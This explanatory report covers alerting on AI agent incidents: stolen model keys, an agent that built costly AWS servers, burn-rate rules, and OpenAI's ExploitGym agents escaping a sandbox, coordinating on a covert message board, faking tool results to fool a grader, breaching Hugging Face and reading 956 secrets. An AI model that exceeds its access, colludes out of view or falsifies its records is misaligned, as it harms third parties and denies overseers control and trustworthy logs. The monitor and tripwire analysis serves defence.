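InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a theft from a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves took long-lived access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in one day by using Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The card charge revealed the theft, but InfoQ doesn't say when the charge appeared. The agency had been testing a chatbot built on Haiku, a cheap Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to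 Bedrock, where all models had been on by default since AWS removed a separate access switch in 2025.

A larger theft took place on February 11 and 12, 2026. Techzine reports that someone used a stolen key to run up $82,314 in charges for Google's Gemini models. The victims, three developers in Mexico, normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services, so the charges from those two days equaled about 38 years of their normal spending.

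Model keys attract thieves because a stolen key can be used to run up thousands of dollars of usage almost at once, according to Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect quoted by InfoQ. Someone who steals ordinary cloud access, he says, still needs infrastructure that makes money, such as servers that mine cryptocurrency.

An attacker may send cheap requests before expensive ones. Business Standard describes an attacker who used a stolen cloud identity to run several models in several regions and sent small requests to check that the service was still available. Such checks barely affect a bill, but an alarm on the first request to an unfamiliar model or region could catch them. At the agency, a single request to any model other than Haiku would have justified paging someone.

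### The agent that kept building servers

On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practice running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) reports in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent said its user wanted an index of the network by the following week. The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account.

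The agent decided it needed five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole system, InfoQ reports. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

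The $6,531.30 was an AWS bill, mostly for infrastructure, so an alarm on model tokens might not have gone off. A request to create a server takes a few lines of text, however expensive the server is. A cost alarm should therefore cover everything that can be bought with the agent's credentials. InfoQ recommends separate alarms on the CloudTrail events for new servers and new template deployments. These events appear within minutes.

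Other loops raise the model bill directly. In an example on AWS re:Post, Amazon's community site, costs triple, and investigators find a search agent making 22 tool calls per request instead of the usual three.

Each step of a loop also tends to cost more than the one before. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* points out that agents send their full context to the model again at every step. If the first request contains 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a session of n steps uses:

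input tokens = 5,000 × n + 1,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten steps use 95,000 tokens and 100 steps use 5.45 million, so ten times the steps use 57 times the tokens. The CNCF post calls this growth geometric, but when each step adds the same amount to the context, growth is quadratic, which is slower. If the agent normally takes ten steps with one tool call each, Amazon's alarm at five times the average token count fires at step 27, and the alarm at three times the usual number of tool calls fires at step 31.

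The bill grows more slowly than the token count if the provider caches text that the model has already read. Bedrock charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*.

### Why the spike should last

A single expensive window is often just a big task. A coding agent may spend many times its average while it rewrites a large program, and then stop. An M-of-N rule waits for more evidence:

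alarm if at least M of the last N windows exceed the threshold

In the invented sessions below, each window lasts five minutes, the threshold is $10, and the rule requires four high windows out of the last six.

| Minutes | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large task | $19 | $24 | $16 | $2 | $2 | $3 | No alarm |
| Steady loop | $11 | $12 | $13 | $15 | $16 | $18 | Alarm after 20 minutes |
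| Loop with pauses | $14 | $15 | $3 | $16 | $2 | $17 | Alarm after 30 minutes |

The large task and the loop with pauses cost almost the same, $66 and $67, but only the loop sets off the alarm. A rule that required four high windows in a row would miss the loop. Such pauses are plausible because model providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and an agent that reaches the limit has to wait.

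The rule can also cut false alarms. If 5% of harmless windows exceeded the threshold, a hundred agents would produce 1,440 false alarms a day under a rule that fired on every high window. Requiring four high windows out of six lowers the chance of a false alarm at each check to about one in 11,600, which gives two or three a day. This estimate assumes that high windows occur independently, but a two-hour task that stayed above the threshold would fill 24 in a row. The windows therefore need to be long enough that most legitimate tasks finish before the fourth high one.

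An M-of-N rule does not account for how far a window's cost exceeds the threshold. A window that costs $5,000 counts the same as one that costs $11, and the alarm still fires only after three more windows exceed the threshold.

### The burn-rate rule

A burn-rate rule takes the size of the spike into account. Reliability engineers use it to decide when a failing service needs attention. In Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on running reliable services, the aim is to respond before a service uses too much of its error budget, the amount of failure its target allows. For example, a target of 99.9% successful requests leaves an error budget of 0.1%.

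The burn rate measures how fast the budget is going. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly to the end of the period. The same calculation works for money. A budget of $30,000 for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, allows $41.67 an hour. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, which follows Google's approach, calculates the threshold from the share of the budget that may go before someone gets an alert:

burn-rate threshold = 720 hours × 2% / 1 hour = 14.4

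Spending at 14.4 times $41.67 comes to $600 an hour. That rate uses 2% of the monthly budget each hour and would exhaust it in 50 hours.

The rule checks a long window and a short one, and fires only if spending exceeds the threshold in both. The short window is one-twelfth as long. For the $30,000 budget, Splunk's two pairs of windows give these amounts:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Spending in long window | Spending in short window |
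|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | $600 | $50 |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | $1,500 | $125 |

The long window shows that the spending is large enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still going on. Suppose an agent normally spends $40 an hour but gets stuck at 2:00 and spends $1,200 an hour until someone stops it at 3:00. The one-hour total passes $600 at 2:29 and stays above it until 3:31. With the five-minute window added, the alarm still starts at 2:29 but clears at about 3:03, so the person on duty can see almost immediately that stopping the agent worked.

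Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that no rule can achieve the best precision, detection rate, detection time and reset time all at once, so the two pairs of windows are a compromise. If a thief spends $500 an hour overnight while the company's agents are idle, the one-hour rule never fires. The six-hour rule fires after three hours, when the thief has spent $1,500.

The slower, six-hour rule would probably have helped with an expensive failure at Amazon. The Next Web reports that a job using Claude to match author records with product listings cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget (9.6 times the budget) and went unnoticed for five months. If the spending was steady, the six-hour rule would have fired within four hours of the start, but the one-hour rule would not have fired at all.

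Operators who apply these rules to money should check them against normal spending, because a healthy agent is expected to use most of its spending budget, whereas a healthy service may use little of its error budget. If the whole $30,000 is spent over 22 nine-hour working days, the normal burn rate in office hours is already 3.6. The six-hour threshold is then only 1.7 times normal office-hours spending, so a busy afternoon could set off the alarm. Daytime alarms may need a higher threshold, or a comparison with the usual level for that hour.

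Theft is also much easier to notice when each agent or key has its own budget. The theft from the agency averaged $583 an hour over 24 hours. With a monthly budget of $100, more than the agency expected to spend, the one-hour threshold would be $2, and the thieves would reach it in about 12 seconds. In an account that normally spends $41.67 an hour out of a $30,000 monthly budget, the same theft would take 57 minutes to set off the alarm.

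### Token counts arrive before bills

Any lag in the data delays all these alarms. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours and that its budget alerts use the same data, while CloudTrail records a model request within minutes. In the agency's case, an alarm with a ten-minute lag could have fired after about $100, while one with a day's lag could not have fired until the thieves had spent the full $14,000.

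When billing data is delayed, even a fast response can come too late. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked a stolen Gemini key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google Cloud's billing system reported them late.

An operator can estimate cost by multiplying each model's token count by its price per token. Claude Haiku costs a third as much as Claude Sonnet, according to The Next Web, so an agent's cost could triple if it switched from Haiku to Sonnet, even if it used the same number of tokens.

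The counts also have to come from the provider, because a thief uses different software and the stolen requests never appear in the agent's own telemetry. An operator can set an alarm on the difference between the two records. If the provider counts 50 million tokens in an hour and the company's agents report 8 million, 42 million tokens have no known source. Either someone else is using the account or some of the agents have stopped logging. The comparison can reveal a theft too small to affect the burn rate much.

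Billing data is still useful because it includes costs that token counts omit, such as the DN42 agent's servers. But billing alarms can miss some charges. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes a customer who ran up $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges in April 2026. The customer had turned on AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending, 33 days before first using Bedrock. It should have sent an alert when spending was at least $100 and 40% above normal. It sent none because AWS bills Claude through its Marketplace, which the detector did not cover, so the customer's first warning was the invoice.

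Free credits covered the first $8,026.54 and AWS sent no notice when they ran out, which made the charges harder to notice. An alarm should therefore use the cost before credits are applied. The article doesn't establish whether a loop, a theft or ordinary use caused the charges.

AWS (2026) closed this gap on August 19 by extending the detector to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock. Its alerts now break down each cost increase by service, account, region and type of usage. An increase in a region the company never uses suggests theft, while one in an agent's usual region is more consistent with a loop.

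The cause of a spike determines who should receive the alarm. AWS recommends alerting an agent's developers when a spike matches that agent, and the operations team for other infrastructure spikes. This division doesn't cover theft, so the alarm should go to the security team if nobody can match the spending to a known agent.

### Why limits come before alarms

An alarm on live data fires only after some of the money has been spent, and the one-hour burn-rate rule needs $600 of spending before it fires. A group of 200 agents that each made six calls a minute at $0.50 a call would spend that much in one minute. The CNCF post therefore puts hard limits first and treats alarms as the second line of defense. The limits are a maximum number of steps, a call budget for each tool, and a block on identical consecutive calls. Alarms catch slower problems that stay within these limits, such as a context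 that keeps growing.

Limits inside the agent's software don't affect a thief who has taken its key:

| Limit | Looping agent | Thief with the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps per session | Stops the loop | No effect |
| Block on identical consecutive calls | Stops exact repeats | No effect |
| Provider's spending limit on the key | Stops the spending | Stops the spending |
| Access to one cheap model only | Slows the spending | Slows the spending |
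| Ban on large servers | Reduces losses like the DN42 bill | Helps if the key can create servers |

Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who made the agency's case public, recommends account-wide policies that block expensive server types. InfoQ adds that each agent workload should have its own account, so that a strict policy doesn't affect anything else. It also recommends short-lived credentials, which would have given the thieves less time to use the ones they stole from the agency.

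A spending limit can fail if it relies on late data. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes setting an €8 cap before giving a research agent a document of about 65,000 tokens. The agent reported an error, and the user saw no token charges. Four days later, the user learned by email that the cap had paused the service. The bill had reached €138, and the billing page showed over 26 million input tokens, enough to read the document 400 times. The user suspects that the agent did read it that many times, but Google has not confirmed this in the thread.

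Wrong billing data can also trigger a limit by mistake. nocode.tech's *AI Infrastructure Is a House of Cards* describes an AWS error in which a developer whose bill was typically about $5 saw an estimate of $1.7 billion for the month. An automatic cutoff based on that estimate could have shut down a working service. Checking a limit on steps or tokens before each request avoids both the delay and this kind of error.

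Some operators may prefer to have a person approve a cutoff. In the AWS re:Post example, an AI agent investigates the spike and proposes a hard stop, which takes effect only if the operator agrees. Approval makes sense before shutting down an agent that serves all of a company's customers, but when a single session has already passed its step limit, waiting for approval only adds to the bill.

### Harm that costs two cents

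Many harmful actions are too cheap to trigger any cost alarm. The blocked attempt to read a customer's card number in the invented log record used $0.02 of model time, and a successful attempt would have cost about the same. An agent can delete a database with one short command, which may cost less than a reply to a customer.

The support session that emailed a customer's bank details to an outsider would also have cost about as much as a harmless one, so a cost threshold low enough to catch it would set off an alarm for every parcel inquiry.

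## OpenAI's research environment, May to July 2026: warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one.

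OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. It shows that staff had noticed related activity three times before the intrusion began.

The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package server that was allowed to download from the internet. The agents misused the server by leaving notes on it for each other, although they were supposed to work alone, and by making it send requests to the internet for them.

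### What staff saw and how they reacted

The table follows OpenAI's account.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it at the time | How they interpreted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI doesn't say | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for services that answer on a network | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems | The responders advised that the run did not have to stop |
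| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and a monitoring alert followed | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | – | Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 |
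| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related requests by Artifactory roles | Security staff | At first, unexpected behavior in a test; a day later, part of the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face and went public on July 21 |

The best chance to prevent the intrusion was probably on June 27. The alarm had worked, and the responders understood much of what it meant. They had worked out that agents were communicating and using the package server to reach other systems. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server two weeks later, at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

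OpenAI doesn't explain why it let the run continue. It may have taken the port sweep for part of the test, since ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software. But each agent had an assigned target, so checking whether the sweep went beyond those targets would have helped to distinguish the test from an escape.

The situation was also worse than the responders seem to have realized. The evening before the alert, agents had obtained administrator rights on Artifactory, created two administrator accounts and downloaded a plugin to the server. They later used plugins to run commands on it. Staff found an unauthorized account and the plugins on July 5, nearly nine days later.

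By then, two groups of employees had seen the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about it. They had Artifactory rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and blocked the route the agents had used to get administrator rights. These were sensible repairs, but they didn't address the agents' habit of looking for ways to communicate and get online. A search for earlier alerts about the same server or the same test would have found the June 27 alert.

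The alert on July 19 was triggered by an attack that agents made on OpenAI's own systems after the break-in at Hugging Face. It did not detect the break-in either. Hugging Face had already announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI had asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in its investigation.

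This alarm came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the active runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets (covered in the next section) and gained control of one of the machines that ran OpenAI's test infrastructure.

### Alarms that could have fired earlier

OpenAI reconstructed many other events only after the intrusion. The first two columns below come from its report, and the last two are inference, because OpenAI doesn't say which of these events its staff could have seen in a log at the time.

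| Date | Event | Alarm that could have fired | Time before the first data extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote an arbitrary file to the package server | First upload by an agent that only needs to install packages | 82 days |
| May 26 | Agents used the server to reach an outside address of their choice | First request to an unapproved destination | 45 days |
| June 26 | Agents created two administrator accounts | Any new administrator account that no employee requested | 14 days |
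| July 6 | The rebuilt server refused three requests for outside addresses | Any new attempt on a route that agents had just abused | Almost 5 days |
| July 8 | The server contacted a public bug tracker for an agent | First request to an unapproved destination | 3 days |

All five are single events with an expected count of zero, so none of the alarms would have needed a baseline. The expected count is zero because the server's job is to fetch packages from known sources for agents that install them. The upload rule would need care, because the server also stores a copy of each package it downloads, and an alarm on every new file would fire constantly. An alarm on new administrator accounts would be easier to build and would rarely fire by mistake.

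Alarms on denied access look much less promising. The server answered the three requests on July 6 with status code 400 ("bad request"), so a search for the usual denial codes, 401 and 403, would have missed them. Three refusals are also fewer than SecureAuth's thresholds of five blocked tools or ten blocked calls. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then reached it through Artifactory. The first message board caused no denials, because the credential OpenAI gave the agents for installing packages also let them write files.

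A rate alarm would probably have fired, though it is hard to say when. The best numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In the first three hours of the main July message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages by creating folders with the messages as their names. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

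The relevant part of the server's storage contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on July 20, and only about 1.2 million of them belonged to the messages. From a first look, the investigators estimated that less than 5% of the rest, or fewer than a million, came from ordinary package use. By that estimate, the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use had produced, far above Amazon's multiple of three.

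But an operator on July 8 could not have known what ordinary use of this server looked like. OpenAI had rebuilt it two days earlier, so it had almost no history, and a baseline from the old server would have included weeks of misuse. Staff would also have expected a surge, because OpenAI had just launched tens of thousands of agents. Dividing the count by the number of active agents would have corrected for the surge. Counting only newly created folders would have largely made up for the missing history, because installing a package shouldn't require an agent to create any.

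The July 4 outage acted as a rate alarm that went off only when the server failed. An alarm on requests per minute would almost certainly have fired sooner, but OpenAI hasn't published the request counts that would show how much sooner.

Even with a good alarm, OpenAI would have had trouble identifying the agents responsible. Before July 5, many research jobs used the same Artifactory credential, so counting requests by login would have combined the traffic of many unrelated agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential during the repairs. The agents then built the new board with requests that required no login, so those requests could not be counted by login at all. To identify the agents, the log would have had to record which sandbox each request came from.

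Cost would have been a poor signal because OpenAI gave some agents very large budgets to measure the most they could do. Staff could still have used it to decide where to look. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they reasoned for longer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A long session on an unsolved task is harmless in itself, but it deserves closer monitoring than a short session on an easy one.

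### When agents falsify the record

All of these alarms depend on an accurate log. Many ExploitGym agents believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter what the transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows that it returned immediately and printed "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had run something else.

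OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI doesn't say whether they do.

The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The investigators found no sign that anyone had used the technique to hide a large part of an attack, though they could not rule it out. An alarm on commands in a transcript may therefore check a command that never ran. Records from outside the sandbox, such as the package server's own log, are a safer source for alarms unless the agents control that server too, as they did from June 26 to July 5.

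### Would a reasoning monitor have helped?

Models like those in the test write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read it for signs of cheating, theft or attempts to get around restrictions. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations in this incident.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because agents had been online for three days by then and their reasoning was often frank enough to be easy to flag. One wrote that using a leaked Hugging Face token was "potentially outside intended scope". Others called the activity on the message board unethical and refused to take part.

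The claim is still weaker than a test on new data, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring of past runs. It doesn't say whether the deployed monitor includes those improvements, which event would have caused the page, or how often the monitor raises false alarms. The false alarm rate matters in a test with tens of thousands of agents, where one false alarm per 1,000 runs could mean dozens of needless pages.

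Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has shown that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the breach, and its staff let the run continue. Another alert on July 8 or 9 would have prevented the intrusion only if the person who received it had stopped the agents. The monitor would have given that person better evidence, perhaps an agent's own description of its plan. But on June 27 the responders knew about the message board and did not act on it.

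### What outsiders could and couldn't judge

The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess the missed warnings, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded them. The agreement covered the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration from June 26 to July 13. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The late-May sighting and the July 19 alert fall outside those dates. The June 27 alert falls within them, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI told them they were missing no critical steps from that period.

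The investigators also couldn't check OpenAI's report because they didn't see it before publication. Everything known about how the staff reacted therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI accepts some of the blame. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post of the same day says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

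*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for including essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because the on-call staff made the most important decision before the intrusion. Without their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the staff followed a bad rule, misjudged the danger or lacked the authority to stop a run, each of which would need a different remedy.

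A commenter on the forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the kind of access and editorial independence held by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies refused, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents.

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argued in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had tried to fool an automated grader, not people, and warned that future groups of agents might cover their tracks better. If they do, later warnings may be harder to read than the fairly plain ones of May and June.

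### Thirty minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop

OpenAI's new rules mostly concern what happens after an alarm. Its technical report describes these steps:

1. Monitoring software notifies security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after it finds something concerning.
2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
3. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

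Under the third rule, a run now stops unless someone can show that the alert was a mistake. On June 27, the run had continued because nobody decided to stop it. In August, OpenAI was also building software that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short time.

Whether this would have changed the outcome on June 27 depends on what counts as a false alarm. The responders had traced the activity to a known test, which might have been enough to dismiss it under a loose definition. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. Both had happened by June 27, so a responder following the list could not have dismissed the alert just because it came from a test.

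OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Part of the system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the reasoning and the tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

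In November, OpenAI added a faster way to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, each job needs permission when it requests more output from the model, and the software refuses if a monitor or a person has marked the job as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all requests are refused until it works again.

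OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the 35-second halt as part of a wider set of safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet. Under that rule, the first successful request on July 8 could have ended the run without a human decision, if monitoring had detected a request sent through another server.

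The 35 seconds are only the last and shortest part of the delay. Counting from the moment the software finds a problem, a case that needs human judgment could take just over an hour:

30 minutes to notify + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to halt ≈ 61 minutes

That would have been fast enough on July 19. If the 12:03 alert had counted as a severe page, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:34, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. It would have been too slow on July 11, when agents posted Hugging Face credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first extracted data. An alarm triggered by the extraction could have arrived after hundreds of agents had access to the credentials, so staff needed to act on one of the earlier signals.

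A halt also has to reach every agent involved. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed the agents. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's private source code the next day.

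Stopping the models does not remove what they have already set up. A script that agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds and would have kept checking after the models stopped. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

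## The 956 secrets read at OpenAI: alarms on secret stores

On July 19, 2026, while OpenAI's staff were investigating the alert that later led them to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI secret store in the cloud. A secret store holds passwords, keys and tokens, gives them to the programs that need them and logs each read. Programs read secrets all day, so the number of reads is a poor sign of theft, and a record of which program read which secret is more useful.

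### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most of what is known about the reads comes from one entry in the timeline of OpenAI's technical report. Agents stole tokens from the disk of a machine they had broken into. The tokens belonged to a continuous integration system, which builds and tests software automatically. The agents then used cloud credentials to list the contents of the secret store and read 956 secrets.

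| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 14:43 UTC on July 19, with no start or end time |
| Under which identity? | Stolen pipeline tokens and cloud service credentials, with no role named |
| What kinds of secrets? | Master and join keys for the package server Artifactory, and sensor credentials for a security monitoring tool, with no description of the rest |
| Did the store raise an alarm? | No answer |
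| How did staff find the reads? | No answer |
| Has OpenAI replaced the secrets? | No answer |

An alarm about Artifactory's roles fired at 12:03 that day, 2 hours and 40 minutes before the secret reads, so the secrets apparently didn't cause it.

The exact figure of 956 suggests that someone could list the reads afterwards, from either the secret store's log or the agents' transcripts. If they used the store's log, OpenAI had the data an alarm would have needed, though perhaps not soon enough.

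OpenAI doesn't say what the sensor credentials allow or whether the agents used them. If the credentials let a program report as a sensor, a thief could send false data to the tool meant to detect the theft. After such a theft, staff should check the tool's findings against another log until they have replaced the credentials.

Outsiders can't fill in the missing answers, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the attack on OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's account is almost all text, while Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's blog post says even less about the secrets, only that agents "reached cloud secrets".

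### What a secret store logs

A typical record of a read might look like this invented one:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-12-01 03:14:22 UTC |
| Principal | refund-service |
| Operation | Read secret |
| Secret | payment-provider-key |
| Source address | 10.0.4.17 |
| Result | Allowed |

The log should never contain the secret itself, or anyone who can read the log can steal it. The record has no field for the agent's session, because the store records only the principal that logged in. To find the session, an investigator has to match the time and principal with the agent's telemetry. The user may be missing too. Microsoft warns that when an application reads from Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store, the resulting alert doesn't include a user name.

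Some secret stores log nothing until an operator turns logging on. Microsoft requires operators to do this separately for each vault, a container for a group of secrets, and notes that without the log it is often hard to find out which secrets an intruder read.

The best unit for an alarm to count reads by is the pair of principal and secret, rather than the whole store, each principal or each secret. Suppose a company has 200 services and 500 secrets, and each service needs four secrets. Only 800 of the 100,000 possible pairs occur in normal work. A thief who takes over one service and reads a secret at random has a 99.2% chance of creating a pair that has never appeared in the log.

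### New pairs, many secrets and decoys

Three alarms cover most thefts from a store:

1. New pair: a principal reads a secret it has never read before.
2. Many distinct secrets: one principal reads more than, say, ten different secrets within ten minutes.
3. Decoy: anyone reads a secret that no legitimate program uses.

Suppose a service reads three secrets a total of 40 times a day. If one day it also reads a fourth secret once, the total rises to 41, an increase of 2.5%. An alarm set to fire above three times the baseline would need 121 reads. A standard-deviation alarm would also miss the extra read. If the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, σ is about 6.3, so 41 reads are 0.16σ above the average. But the fourth secret creates a new pair, so the first alarm fires at once.

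| What happens that day | Total reads | Rate above 3x | New pair | Over ten secrets in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 40 | No | No | No |
| One read of a fourth secret | 41 | No | Alarm | No |
| A restart loop rereads the usual three secrets | 340 | Alarm | No | No |
| A thief reads 956 secrets in ten minutes | 996 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| A thief reads one of the usual three secrets | 41 | No | No | No |

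In the fourth case, the distinct-secret alarm could fire after about seven seconds. The new-pair rule would fire more than 950 times, so the alarm software should combine one principal's new pairs into a single notification. In the last case, none of the rules would detect the thief, who does exactly what the service does every day. Only another field, such as an unfamiliar source address, could reveal the theft.

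The distinct-secret alarm catches bulk reads by principals with a long history, which the new-pair alarm can miss even though it fires in both cases where the secrets read fall outside the usual set. A continuous integration system might use five secrets for each job and, over a year, have read 600. A thief with its identity could read all 600 in a few minutes without creating a new pair. The new-pair alarm is better against a patient thief, who could read one secret an hour and never reach the distinct-secret alarm's threshold of ten in ten minutes.

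The alarm should count secrets rather than requests. Amazon's store lets one request fetch several secrets, so a thief who reads in batches can take many secrets with far fewer requests.

New pairs also have harmless causes, mostly new software. If each of the 200 services starts using one more secret every three months, the rule produces about two alarms a day. Most of them can be traced to a deployment record, and the rest can go to a ticket queue. A new pair should page someone if the secret is especially powerful, like Artifactory's master key, or if the operator has a complete list of the secrets a service needs and this one isn't on it.

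An alarm on a decoy credential needs no history of reads, because the expected number is zero. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends planting these decoys, known as honeytokens, as tripwires. OpenAI is also adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, though it doesn't describe them.

Decoys work better the more secrets a thief reads. If an operator added 20 decoys to a store with 956 real secrets, a thief who read everything would certainly hit one. A thief who read 100 secrets at random would have about an 89% chance of hitting at least one, and a thief who read ten would have about a 19% chance. Real thieves don't choose at random, so a decoy called "production-admin-key" is probably as useful as several with dull names. An agent might also recognize a decoy, for example because nothing in the company's code refers to it.

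All three alarms should include refused attempts. OpenAI reports that an agent at Hugging Face stole a worker machine's temporary credentials and tried to read secrets from the wider cluster, which refused the attempt. A machine that processes datasets has no reason to request those secrets, so a single refusal would have justified paging someone. Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure Key Vault* rates alerts on refused access as low severity and most alerts on successful access as medium. Those ratings make sense as a measure of damage, since a refused thief gets nothing, but they make less sense for an agent that may try another route within seconds.

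### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google detect

The three largest cloud providers offer built-in detectors for stolen credentials. No detector clearly matches the new-pair alarm, and the documentation doesn't give a learning period for any of them.

Amazon's detector is part of GuardDuty, its threat detection service. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes a medium-severity finding for unusual requests of the kind used to fetch credentials, such as reading one or several secrets. A machine-learning model evaluates every request in the account using factors such as the user, location and request type.

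AWS doesn't list the secret's name among those factors. In the worked example, the same service would make the same type of request from the same place, so GuardDuty might not flag the read of the fourth secret as unusual. In AWS's much more conspicuous example, one principal normally manages and reads secrets through a Java program, and then a different principal starts reading them, some in batches, from a command line outside the company's private network.

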